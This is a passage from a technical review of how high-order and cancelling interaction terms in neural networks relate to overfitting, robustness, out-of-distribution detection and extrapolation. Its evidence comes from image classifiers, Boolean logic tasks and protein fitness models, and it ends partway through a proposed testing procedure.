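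## Evidence from networks trained to favour simple or complex interactions

In ordinary training, high-order interaction terms and the gap between training and test loss grow together. Two studies instead added a term to the training loss that pushed networks toward simple or complex interactions, and each compared how the resulting networks behaved.

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* extends a 2021 conference paper by Deng, Ren and colleagues, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*. Both papers use a measure of complexity that differs from the order of a term.

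### Interactions at a given context size

The measure starts from two variables, i and j, and a set S of other variables that are present:

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The number of variables in S is the context size. Averaging Δ over all sets S of the same size gives the pair's interaction at that context size. The papers call the context size the "order", although the interaction is always between two variables and those in S are only the background. For example, "not" and "good" have an interaction of −2.7 when no other word is present (context size 0). With "only" also present, the same two words might hardly interact.

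Δ(i, j, S) is the sum of the AND coefficients of every set that contains i, j and any number of variables from S. An AND term of order k therefore counts only in contexts that include its other k − 2 variables. With ten variables, a single AND term of +1 that includes the pair contributes these amounts:

| Order of the AND term | Context size 0 | Context size 4 | Context size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
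| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An interaction that is strong in large contexts and weak in small ones implies high-order terms. Strength at the largest context size is not enough on its own, because terms of every order contribute fully there.

To compare context sizes, the researchers averaged the absolute value of the interaction over many pairs and inputs, then divided by the mean over all context sizes. In networks for images, text, three-dimensional objects and tabular data, they found that interactions were strong when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the variables were present, and weak in between.

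The same independent noise gives a U shape in this measure and a spindle, which is largest in the middle, in AND coordinates. This measure averages over contexts, and with ten variables, a pair has 70 contexts of size 4 but only one of size 0 and one of size 8. Averaging over 70 contexts reduces the error from the noise to about an eighth of its size in a single context. The researchers explain the U shape in a similar way, assuming that training updates from different contexts point in unrelated directions and so mostly average out at middle sizes.

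### How the extra losses work

The encouraging and suppressing losses both use the change in a network's output as more of the input becomes visible:

1. Choose a random set of variables that makes up a fraction r1 of the input, and a larger set that contains it and makes up a fraction r2.
2. Run the network with only the smaller set visible, and again with only the larger set visible.
3. For each class, take the logit from the larger set and subtract r2/r1 times the logit from the smaller set.
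4. Convert these differences into class probabilities, as if they were ordinary logits.
5. The encouraging loss rewards a high probability for the correct class. The suppressing loss rewards equal probabilities for all classes, so that the differences carry no information about the class.
6. Add either loss, or both, to the usual classification loss.

The factor r2/r1 removes the effects of single variables. If each variable only added its own amount to the output, the larger set would add r2/r1 times as much as the smaller set on average. When r1 is 0, the researchers subtract the blank score instead, which does not remove the effects of single variables.

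For the image classifiers, they used three versions:

| Network | Extra loss | What the loss asks for |
|---|---|---|
| small-context | suppressing, 0.7 to 1 | with 30% of the patches masked, the differences between class logits are 70% of those for the whole image |
| middle-context | encouraging, 0.3 to 0.7 | the change between 30% and 70% visible identifies the class |
| large-context | suppressing, 0 to 0.5 | with half the patches masked, the logits say no more about the class than those of a blank image |

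The differences in step 3 contain interactions at all context sizes up to about r2 times the number of variables, but in practice the losses mainly changed the strength of interactions in the range from r1 to r2.

### The loss gap and the accuracy

The small-context networks had the smallest gap between training and test loss in all four comparisons, and the large-context networks had the largest.

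| Network and data | Measure | Small-context | Normal | Large-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | training loss | 0.093 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| | loss gap | 0.384 | 0.580 | 0.761 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | training loss | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | loss gap | 0.396 | 0.507 | 0.614 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | training loss | 0.188 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| | loss gap | 1.66 | 2.76 | 2.88 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | training loss | 0.226 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
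| | loss gap | 1.75 | 2.98 | 3.35 |

Poor fit to the training data, which can make a network's gap small, does not explain these results. Adding the training loss to the gap gives AlexNet a test loss on CIFAR-10 of 0.477 for the small-context version, 0.584 for the normal version and 0.765 for the large-context version, so the small-context version also did best on new images by this measure. The normal and large-context versions had the same training loss to three decimals, but their gaps differed by 0.18.

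Deng and colleagues reported accuracies in 2021 for networks with the same three loss settings. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet classified 86.97% of test images correctly in its small-context version, 88.52% in its normal version and 88.68% in its large-context version. The large-context version was thus slightly more accurate than the other two, although it had the highest test loss. Large-context networks were more accurate than small-context ones in all three architectures on CIFAR-10 and less accurate in all three on Tiny-ImageNet, by at most 2.6 percentage points.

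Loss and accuracy can disagree because loss also depends on confidence. A wrong answer adds 2.3 to the total loss if the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.1, and 6.9 if it gave 0.001, but it counts as one error in both cases. The large-context networks were probably more confident when they were wrong, which is a weakness if someone relies on the probabilities but does not mean that they made more mistakes.

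The small-context loss may also reduce overfitting simply because it trains the network to classify images with 30% of their patches missing, much like training on randomly masked images. A control network trained on masked images in the ordinary way would show how much of the reduction in overfitting comes from the masking rather than from the change in interactions.

### Global shape

The researchers expected large-context networks to rely more on an object's overall layout. To test this, they masked image patches either at random or only around the edges, which keeps the center intact. Large-context networks did much better with the center intact than with random masking. For small-context networks the difference was slight, and on Tiny-ImageNet they sometimes did better with random masking.

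This agrees with the prediction, but the training loss produces part of the result directly. It trained the large-context networks to extract no class information from images with half their patches missing at random, so they should do badly on such images. Removing patches at random rarely leaves a solid central block, so the loss did little to train the networks to ignore one. Masks unlike those used in training would better test whether the networks use shape.

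### Accuracy under attack

The researchers also used adversarial noise to attack networks that classify rows from two datasets, one from a census with 12 input variables and one about television commercials with 10. The attack changed each variable in many small steps, by at most 0.6 in total for the census data and 0.2 for the commercials. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs that each network still classified correctly.

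| Network | Small-context | Normal | Middle-context | Large-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, census | 42.40 | 38.22 | 15.93 | 7.31 |
| 8 layers, census | 44.65 | 39.33 | 18.10 | 2.02 |
| 5 layers, commercials | 29.76 | 27.01 | 23.70 | 22.00 |
| 8 layers, commercials | 28.86 | 25.92 | 22.55 | 20.58 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the effect is much larger on the census data. These figures first appeared in the appendix of the 2021 paper, which describes a different training method from the one used for the image classifiers. Here, the small-context and large-context networks were each trained with both an encouraging and a suppressing loss, weighted at 10 for the small-context version and 1 for the large-context version. The loss gaps and the attack results therefore come from different networks.

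Context size alone also cannot easily explain the results for the middle-context networks. Normal networks usually have strong interactions in large contexts, yet they resisted attacks better than networks trained to favour middle-sized contexts. The extra loss term may make a network more vulnerable in some other way. Deng and colleagues caution that complexity does not fully determine robustness, because networks trained on adversarial examples have interactions that are harder to disturb.

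Complex terms can make a network sensitive to small changes even without cancellation. If ten features each fall from 1 to 0.98, their average falls by 2%, but their product falls by 18%, even though it is a single AND term with nothing to cancel it. Cancellation can make a network even more sensitive. In the bird classifier f, the same 2% fall in the yellow-breast variable alone takes the output from 1 to 0. A successful attack does not show whether the sensitivity it exploited came from cancellation or from complex terms alone.

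A natural shift such as winter changes many parts of a photograph by large amounts, but unlike an attack, it is not chosen to do the most damage to a particular network. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied how training against attacks affects performance after a shift. In their model of the data, one feature always matches the correct class and another matches it in most, but not all, training examples. They trained a linear classifier, perturbed the data to mislead it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data.

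When the unreliable feature was the easier one to read, the second classifier could depend on it more and so perform worse once the correlation disappeared. When the correlation in the training data was weaker, one common type of perturbation instead made the classifier perform better after the shift. Training against attacks can therefore make a classifier either better or worse at handling a shift, so the attack results above are weak evidence about how those networks would perform in winter.

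### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The other intervention used inputs from outside the training data, but it tested whether networks could recognize them as unfamiliar. Cheng, Jiang and Li, in *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), measured AND coefficients, so "order" has its usual meaning here. They compared ordinary image classifiers with classifiers trained by four methods designed to improve detection:

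- CSI and DAL add artificially shifted examples to the training data.
- LogitNorm rescales the logits during training.
- T2FNorm does the same with the network's internal features.

The experiments used three architectures, trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from collections of house numbers, textures and other objects. On these images, all four methods increased the relative strength of interaction terms whose order was above three quarters of the number of variables, and reduced it for terms whose order was below one quarter.

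Noise could produce some of this change. Cheng, Jiang and Li average the absolute size of the terms at each order and compute each order's share. If the terms for ten variables came only from independent output errors, the top three orders would have 67% of the total, because the errors in the terms grow with order. A method that weakens a network's output on unfamiliar images without making it less irregular would therefore seem to add high-order terms.

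They then trained networks with the suppressing loss, but without the factor r2/r1. The "low-order" networks used the range 0.7 to 1 in this loss, and the "high-order" networks used 0 to 0.3. The table gives two standard measures of detection, each averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images. FPR95, the first number in each cell, is the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. AUROC, the second, is the chance, in percent, that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50.

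| Training data and network | Normal | Low-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 62.03 / 88.48 | 91.45 / 73.07 | 53.05 / 89.53 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 50.09 / 89.12 | 88.63 / 69.29 | 51.32 / 88.97 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 56.99 / 89.02 | 85.13 / 70.16 | 61.64 / 86.63 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 79.70 / 78.15 | 92.69 / 51.52 | 75.82 / 79.45 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 78.95 / 78.30 | 89.98 / 58.77 | 81.51 / 77.28 |
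| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 78.01 / 76.90 | 90.33 / 54.46 | 82.51 / 73.92 |

The low-order networks were much worse at detection, and some performed close to chance on CIFAR-100. The high-order networks did better than normal ones in two cases and slightly worse in four, and their average FPR95 was almost the same. Detection therefore seems to need something that the low-order loss removes, but strengthening high-order interactions does not reliably improve it.

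It is less certain that detection suffers because high-order terms are missing. The low-order loss trains a network to draw the same distinctions between classes from 70% of an image as from the whole image. Such a network may learn to ignore anything odd in the remaining 30%, and a detector needs that information. The loss even penalizes a network that only adds up evidence from each patch, because the last 30% of the patches would still help to identify the class. The results also omit the networks' classification accuracy, so the low-order networks may have been worse classifiers in general.

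Cheng, Jiang and Li also looked at why some unfamiliar images are harder to detect. Images from collections similar to the training data, such as CIFAR-100 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, produced average interactions closer to those on familiar images than house numbers or textures did. All four detection methods reduced this similarity.

### Detecting a shift and surviving it

Complex interactions are associated with overfitting in one study and good detection in the other. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a network that detects a shift may still give wrong answers after it. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in sunny weather. It should still recognize another car in snow (a covariate shift), but if it encounters a deer, a class it never learned (a semantic shift), it should reject the input rather than guess.

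The same kind of interaction can help a network with the deer and hurt it in the snow. Suppose two networks recognize herons from ten parts of the bird, and each labels an image a heron if its score is above 2. One network adds 0.4 for every visible part. The other has a single AND term that adds 4 only when all ten parts are visible.

| Image | Heron parts present | Score from adding parts | Score from one AND term |
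|---|---|---|---|
| heron in summer | 10 | 4.0 | 4 |
| heron with one part under snow | 9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| stork, a class absent from the training data | 8 | 3.2 | 0 |

The first network correctly accepts the snowy heron but also wrongly accepts the stork. The second rejects both, which is correct for the stork but wrong for the heron. Neither network has canceling terms, and their results differ only because of interaction order, so it is risky to use either study as evidence about cancellation.

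Real detection methods can show the same conflict. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that trains a network to be maximally uncertain about extra images from outside its classes. On CIFAR-10, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted fell from 41.96% to 6.63%. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but accuracy on test images with added noise fell from 87.35% to 72.57%. The network had apparently learned to be uncertain about noisy images of familiar classes too.

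Increasing the weight of this training improved detection but also increased errors on noisy images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this conflict. When noisy familiar images and unfamiliar images are hard for the network to tell apart, high uncertainty about the unfamiliar ones forces a higher loss on the noisy ones.

The paper's own method avoids this conflict by letting the network flag an input as unfamiliar without making its class probabilities less certain. It accepted only 5.89% of unfamiliar images and classified 88.01% of noisy ones correctly. On a larger collection with 200 classes, the older method also lost almost no accuracy on noisy images, but it improved detection only a little.

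These tests did not include the four methods that Cheng, Jiang and Li studied, but there is related evidence on one of them, LogitNorm. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) argues that LogitNorm pulls a network's internal features toward a single point, and that this reduces classification accuracy.

Detectors can also react to the wrong kind of change. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading methods of the time relied too heavily on changes in appearance and could easily reject familiar classes that looked different. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) urges researchers to decide in advance whether a model should handle a shift or report it. Reporting a shift is sometimes right even when the classes stay the same. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution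 Detection* (2026) points out that a change in appearance alone (a covariate shift) can make the original task impossible, as when snow hides the whole heron.

### Complexity changed, but cancellation was not controlled

Both intervention studies describe their networks by how interaction strength is distributed across context sizes or orders. Networks with very different amounts of cancellation can have the same distribution. For example, the fragile bird classifier f and the simple rule x1x2x3 both have only third-order AND terms, and both have relative strengths of 0, 1 and 2 at context sizes 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Yet the two terms of f nearly cancel, while x1x2x3 has only one term and so no cancellation.

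The large-context loss may have increased cancellation by accident. Suppose a network with ten patches follows that loss exactly. Its score stays at 0 until five patches are visible, then rises by 0.2 with each additional patch. The intact image scores 1, but the AND terms have a gross strength of 381 and a cancellation ratio of 0.003. If each patch added 0.1 instead, the intact image would still score 1, with a gross strength of 1 and no cancellation. The larger loss gap of the large-context networks could therefore come partly from cancellation, but the published strengths are not enough to tell.

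Zhang and colleagues measured cancellation directly in 2026, but in networks trained in the ordinary way. To test whether cancellation itself does harm, researchers would have to change the gross strength while holding constant the distribution across orders, the accuracy and the exposure to masked inputs. They would also have to test the networks on shifted images of familiar classes, because the loss gap and the detection scores don't measure accuracy on such images.

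## Evidence from models tested outside their training data

Researchers have tested models on logic functions with some inputs withheld, on images in which a shortcut stops working, and on proteins many mutations away from the training set. They did not measure cancellation, but their results include cases where high-order terms helped, did harm or were missing. We can also calculate the cancellation by hand for the logic functions.

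### Logic functions with a withheld region

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained networks on all the inputs in one region and tested them on the rest. Each variable is either +1 or −1, so every function can be written as a sum of products of variables, each multiplied by a Walsh coefficient. The paper calls the order of a term its degree.

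Suppose the correct output is x1·x2, but x2 is +1 in every training example. Then x1·x2 equals x1 throughout training, and every mixture

(1 − a)·x1 + a·x1·x2

fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of a. On the withheld inputs x2 is −1, so the correct output is −x1, while the mixture gives (1 − 2a)·x1. A learner that prefers low orders chooses a = 0 and outputs x1, which has the wrong sign on every withheld input. Its squared error is 4 each time, and a model that always answered 0 would have an error of only 1. Getting the sign right requires a to be above ½.

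The second-order term is needed here only because the target is x1·x2. If the correct rule were x1, the low-order learner would be right everywhere and any second-order term would add error. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the experiment shows how a network generalizes to inputs outside that data.

Abbe and colleagues define the preference precisely. From all functions that fit the training data, they select those with the smallest sum of squared Walsh coefficients at the highest order, then from these the ones with the smallest sum at the next order down, and so on. Only one function remains, because if two did, their average would also fit the data and would have a smaller sum at some order. They call this function the min-degree interpolator, and "low-order solution" below refers to it.

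*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the low-order solution never uses a variable that stayed at +1 throughout training, because replacing that variable with 1 lowers the order of every term that contained it and leaves the training outputs unchanged. If the correct function depends on that variable, the low-order solution is wrong on some of the withheld inputs.

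### Which networks prefer low orders

Abbe and colleagues prove the preference for the random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The proof applies when the target depends on a fixed number of variables, as the number of hidden units and the total number of variables, d, grow very large. A random hidden unit has a squared correlation of about 1/d^k with a product of k variables, so building a high-order term takes large output weights. Gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. If the correlations followed this formula exactly, a would be 1/(d + 1), or about 0.06 with 16 variables.

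The result depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies. The preference for low orders is weaker with ReLU, a very common choice, and squaring gives single variables no advantage over pairs.

The paper also has proofs for two kinds of linear network, with targets that are weighted sums of the variables. If one variable never changes in training, the network learns a constant in its place. The proofs don't apply to x1·x2, which a linear network cannot compute.

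For Transformers, the design behind most language models, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only Transformers, in which every position can use information from every other, on three functions of 15 variables. All three times the network learned something very close to the low-order solution. One target was

x0·x1 − 1.25·x1·x2 + 1.5·x2·x0,

and the product of the three variables was always +1 in training. Each pairwise product then equals the remaining variable, so x2 − 1.25·x0 + 1.5·x1 fits just as well. On the withheld inputs, where the product is −1, this simpler function gives exactly the negative of the correct answer.

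A wide two-layer network and a network with four ordinary hidden layers both had a weaker preference and kept part of the higher-order terms. Large learning rates could strengthen those terms further. Some causal Transformers, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions, were also exceptions. The table gives the average value of *a* over ten runs with 16 variables, for versions with and without explicit information about each variable's position.

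| Target | Variable fixed at +1 | a, without position information | a, with position information |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0·x1 | x0 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x14·x15 | x15 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| x2·x8 | x2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| five other cases | | 0.06 or less | 0.02 or less |

Only the first network, at 0.55, has the right sign on withheld inputs, and its output there is a tenth of the correct size.

An encoder-only Transformer almost recovered the correct function when the target was a product of four variables, one of them fixed, and the input contained no other variables. Adding a few irrelevant variables quickly shrank the fourth-order term. The preference for low orders therefore seems strongest when a rule depends on only a small part of a large input, as it often does in photographs and text.

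### Low-order solutions can have large canceling terms

A preference for low orders does not guarantee small terms. In this coding, the parity of ten variables is the product of all ten, a single Walsh term with a coefficient of 1. Suppose the training data include only inputs with at most two −1s. Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one function with terms up to order 2 fits such data. In this example it is

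36 − 8·(sum of the ten variables) + (sum of the 45 pairwise products).

When every variable is +1, this gives 36 − 80 + 45 = 1, which is correct. When every variable is −1, it gives 36 + 80 + 45 = 161, but the correct answer is still 1.

| Number of −1s | Correct output | Low-order solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 7 |
| 5 | −1 | 31 |
| 10 | 1 | 161 |

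The average squared error over all 1,024 inputs is 1,982. The large opposing terms balance on the training data but not elsewhere, as the warning about cancellation predicts. The coefficients in the bird classifier were invented for illustration, but these coefficients follow from a preference that real networks have. However, the opposing terms are low-order, and fixing the error takes a tenth-order term. A warning that treats cancellation and high order as a single sign of failure would therefore be right about cancellation here but wrong about high order.

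Abbe and colleagues found the same trend when they trained a network with several hidden layers on the parity of 15 variables and limited the number of −1s in the training data. Tighter limits made the coefficient of the product of all 15 variables smaller and the low-order coefficients larger.

The next table compares this example with three simpler ones. Gross strength and the cancellation ratio are in Walsh coordinates, and the ratio is computed on the input where every variable is +1. Majority is the value that at least two of the three variables have.

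| Correct function | Missing from training | Low-order solution | Gross strength, correct / low-order | Ratio, correct / low-order | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | x2 = −1 | x1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 |
| x1·x2 | both −1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 4 |
| majority of three | x1 and x2 both −1 | ½(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3) | 2 / 3 | 0.5 / 0.33 | 2 |
| parity of ten | more than two −1s | the function above | 1 / 125 | 1 / 0.28 | 160 |

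The low-order solution in the first row has no canceling terms but is wrong on every withheld input, so a high ratio does not prevent failure. Gross strength does limit how large an error can be, because two outputs of the same function can differ by at most twice its Walsh gross strength. A function with a gross strength of 1 that is right on its training data could not have made an error of 160.

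AND coordinates would be misleading in the parity example because they show more cancellation in the correct function than in the low-order solution, which is off by 160 when all ten variables are at −1. On that input, with +1 as the baseline, the correct function has a gross strength of 59,048 and a ratio of 0, while the low-order solution has a gross strength of 200 and a ratio of 0.8.

### Simple shortcuts that displace reliable features

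In these logic problems, the training data give no reason to choose the correct function. Networks can also ignore a reliable feature that is fully visible in training if a simpler one is available.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Images in one class showed a 0 above a car, and images in the other showed a 1 above a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, although the photograph is harder to classify. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

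The researchers tested which half of the image each network used by swapping that half for the same half of a randomly chosen image. Swapping the photographs had no effect on any of the four networks, but swapping the digits completely scrambled their outputs. If the digits had appeared only in the training set, the networks would have failed on images without them, even though the photographs still showed the right answer.

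Experiments on artificial data gave the same result. Each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to determine the class. One feature separated the classes with a single threshold. The other 49 were "slab" features, whose values alternate between the classes in five bands, so reading one takes four thresholds. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature. They still did so when there were 249 slab features, and when they were trained with dropout or a penalty on large weights.

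Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is less accurate. In another version, it predicted the class only 95% of the time, while the slab features, now with seven bands, were always right. Fully connected networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. When the researchers removed that feature before training, the same networks reached 100%. Neither averaging several networks nor training against adversarial attacks, two common remedies for fragile models, made the networks use the slab features.

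These results are evidence against the idea that simple networks are safe, but Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, not by interaction order. A slab feature needs several pieces but depends on only one coordinate, so it involves no interactions. Recognizing a truck probably does require interactions among parts of the photograph, which makes the image experiment more relevant here.

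That experiment also gives another example of failure without cancellation. Suppose we treat the digit and the photograph as two input variables. A network that ignores the photograph has a term for the digit, no term for the photograph and no interaction between them, so its cancellation ratio is 1. (There may still be opposing terms among the parts of the digit.)

It is less clear how often this happens with natural data. Shah and colleagues suggest that it explains many failures under distribution shift because they hypothesize that misleading features tend to be simple, but they designed the shortcut in their own data to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias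 for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also harm some groups in a dataset even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model.

### Predicting proteins far from the training data

Proteins provide a more natural test because laboratories usually measure variants close to one known sequence, but engineers want predictions for variants with many more mutations.

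High-order terms should matter more further from the wild type because variants with more mutations can have more of them. Relative to the wild type, a variant with two mutations has no third-order terms, while one with ten can have 120 third-order terms and 210 fourth-order terms. A model without high-order terms can therefore do well near the wild type and get steadily worse further away.

Sethi and Zhou, in *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*, measured how much higher-order interactions improve predictions on ten datasets. They modified a Transformer so that its number of attention layers sets the highest order of interaction it can represent. One layer allows interactions between two sites, two layers allow up to four, and three allow up to eight. An S-shaped curve then converts the summed effects into a prediction of the measured trait. The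 gain in test R² from each extra layer measures the benefit of the orders it adds.

On randomly chosen test variants, high-order terms usually made a modest difference. A model with single-mutation effects and the curve already had an R² above 0.55 in every dataset. High-order terms helped most in the data on the abundance of a domain of the human protein GRB2, where interactions among three or more sites explained 15% of the total variance, nearly two thirds of what all the interactions explained.

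Sethi and Zhou then trained models on a random 20% of the variants and grouped the rest by distance, measured as the average number of sites at which they differed from the training variants. For the shell protein of the virus AAV2, the R² of the additive model fell from about 0.8 for nearby variants to 0.4 for distant ones. The eighth-order model outperformed it by a fairly constant margin. This margin came mainly from pairwise terms near the training data, but beyond an average distance of 10, terms of order three to eight accounted for nearly all of it and explained an extra 10% to 12% of the variance.

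The green fluorescent protein cgreGFP showed a similar pattern. At a distance of 9, the eighth-order model still had an R² of 0.48, while the additive model dropped below about 0.35 beyond that distance. High-order terms were moderately or very important at a distance in three of four further datasets, and almost unimportant in the fourth.

The random 20% included some distant variants, so this test measures accuracy where training data are sparse rather than absent. In a stricter test, the researchers trained on single and double mutants of four related fluorescent proteins and tested on variants with more mutations. In another, they trained on variants of one of the four proteins and tested on variants of the other three, which differ from it at 18% to 83% of their sites. High-order terms improved the predictions in both of these stricter tests, and in the second they sometimes contributed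 at least as much as the pairwise terms.

A reviewer of the first version questioned whether one S-shaped curve can capture the output scale. The concern is fair because high-order terms could compensate for a poorly fitting curve, and distant variants often have extreme values. But Sethi and Zhou's plots of predicted against measured values show no leftover bend, and the curve they fitted with pairwise terms was very similar to the one they fitted with eighth-order terms. Their results are the clearest evidence here that high-order terms can improve predictions after a shift.

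### Designing proteins far from the training data

Complex models do less well when researchers use them to choose new proteins. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) used models trained on single and double mutants of GB1, the small protein domain from earlier sections, to design variants with 5 to 50 mutations. They made the variants and tested them in yeast. The journal version is Freschlin, Fahlberg and colleagues (2024).

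Before any design work, the models were tested on an existing dataset of variants with up to four mutations, at four sites known to interact strongly. All the models were much less accurate on variants with three or four mutations than on those with one or two. The linear model, which cannot represent interactions, was clearly the worst. A network that uses the protein's three-dimensional structure did best at picking out the best 100 of 121,174 quadruple mutants.

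For the new designs, the researchers searched for sequences that each model scored highly and kept 41 per model at each of six distances.

| Model | Designs with 5 or 10 mutations | Designs with many more mutations |
|---|---|---|
| linear | nearly all bound better than the wild type | mostly failed to fold |
| fully connected network | nearly all bound better than the wild type | mostly failed to fold |
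| single convolutional networks | some worked, but few with 10 mutations bound strongly | often folded but did not bind |
| structure-based network | some worked, but few with 10 mutations bound strongly | often folded but did not bind, even with 50 mutations |
| 100 convolutional networks combined | as good as the linear model | one design with 20 mutations bound weakly |

The linear model came last in the first test and shared first place in the second. One reason may be that design is a harder test than prediction. Searching for the highest score tends to find sequences that a model scores too high, and a flexible model can make this error in more ways. Designs from the linear model and the fully connected network contained only mutations that are beneficial individually, mostly at a few sites. Designs from the other networks had changes across the whole protein, including regions with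 known interactions.

The fully connected network can also represent interactions, so the results do not simply show that interactions are harmful. The researchers did not measure the strength of the networks' high-order terms, and the networks differ in other ways too.

The researchers trained 100 copies of one convolutional network on the same data, changing only the random starting parameters. The copies agreed within two mutations of the wild type but diverged more and more beyond that, with some predictions too extreme to be plausible. Using the median or a low percentile of the 100 predictions restored good designs at 5 and 10 mutations. Much of the single networks' failure therefore came from parts of the function that the training data did not constrain. Large opposing terms could be among those parts, but copies can also diverge because of a single unconstrained term that nothing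 cancels.

Other work on fluorescent proteins suggests that a designer does not always need data on high-order interactions. *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* reported the measurements that Sethi and Zhou used for their four proteins. Its linear models explained 59% to 82% of the variance, and it used neural networks to design new variants far from the known ones. A commentary, *Lighting up protein design*, concludes that data on single mutations and small groups of mutations were enough to design these variants. This is compatible with Sethi and Zhou's findings, because a designer needs only some sequences that work, while Sethi and Zhou scored predictions for every variant in the test set.

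Success on distant proteins also does not prove that a model has learned any interactions. MULTI-evolve uses measurements of single and double mutants to predict variants with more mutations. Critics discussed on preLights, a site about preprints, point out that the original work did not compare the method with a simple additive model, which might have predicted the same variants equally well.

A network trained on too little data may not learn any interactions. In simulations for Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025), a network with two hidden layers began to learn pairwise interactions (epistasis) only when the number of training examples was at least 20% of the number of possible pairs of sites. At that threshold, 10,000 examples are enough for only about 300 sites. With much less data, the network learned additive effects and performed like linear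 regression. The test data came from the same population as the training data, so these simulations do not show what happens after a shift. They do show that a network should be checked for interactions before its performance, good or bad, is attributed to them.

### Comparing interaction terms with accuracy after a shift

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues come closest to relating the two directly. They compared their GB1 networks' Walsh coefficients with measured ones, and also scored the networks' predictions for 8,309 variants with three or four mutations, more than any training variant had. The rank correlation in the table measures how well each model orders the variants from worst to best, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

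| Model | R² on variants with 3 or 4 mutations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| linear regression | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| standard network | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| separate encoding of each site | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| separate nonlinear encoding of each site | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| encoding that includes pairs of sites | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Building pairwise interactions into the encoding gave no detectable advantage over encoding each site separately. The extra hidden layers that improved the standard network's third-order coefficients also improved its predictions for the distant variants. With four layers instead of two, its average R² on those variants rose by a statistically significant 0.16.

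In this network, accuracy after the shift and the quality of the third-order terms improved together. The network with a separate encoding of each site also predicted distant variants better with four layers, by 0.07, but its third-order terms did not improve significantly. The deeper networks also had more parameters, so better interaction terms may not have caused the better predictions.

This comparison also requires independent measurements of the true interactions to check whether a network's terms are correct. Such measurements usually do not exist for photographs and text. The cancellation ratio is attractive because it needs only the network's own outputs.

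The GB1 experiment could still provide a direct test of cancellation with little extra work. The standard network's R² on distant variants had a standard deviation of 0.15 across 20 training seeds, even though every run used the same training data. The GB1 data include 109,235 sets of 16 variants in which every combination of four mutations has a measured value. Researchers could compute the gross strength and cancellation ratio of each network's predictions on these sets, then check whether the networks with larger opposing terms predicted distant variants worse.

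## Designing a test for a particular network

Researchers can compare a GB1 network's terms with measured interactions, but for an image classifier they have to test whether the terms predict anything. The proposed procedure below combines checks from earlier sections and is not an established protocol. Steps 1 to 4 examine one kind of network, while steps 5 and 6 need many networks because they test whether the warning holds in general.

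| Step | Reason | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the variables, baseline, output scale and cancellation index | each choice can create or hide cancellation | another reasonable choice reverses the result |
| 2. Compute the terms for at least five training seeds and subtract the noise | noise alone produces large opposing terms | repeating the measurement changes the index as much as switching networks does |
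| 3. Set aside cancellation that a scale correction or a second coordinate system removes | it comes from the description of the network | the fitted curve follows individual outputs |
| 4. Separate the correlated features in real inputs | terms matter only if the data can pull them apart | the output jumps just as much for control features |
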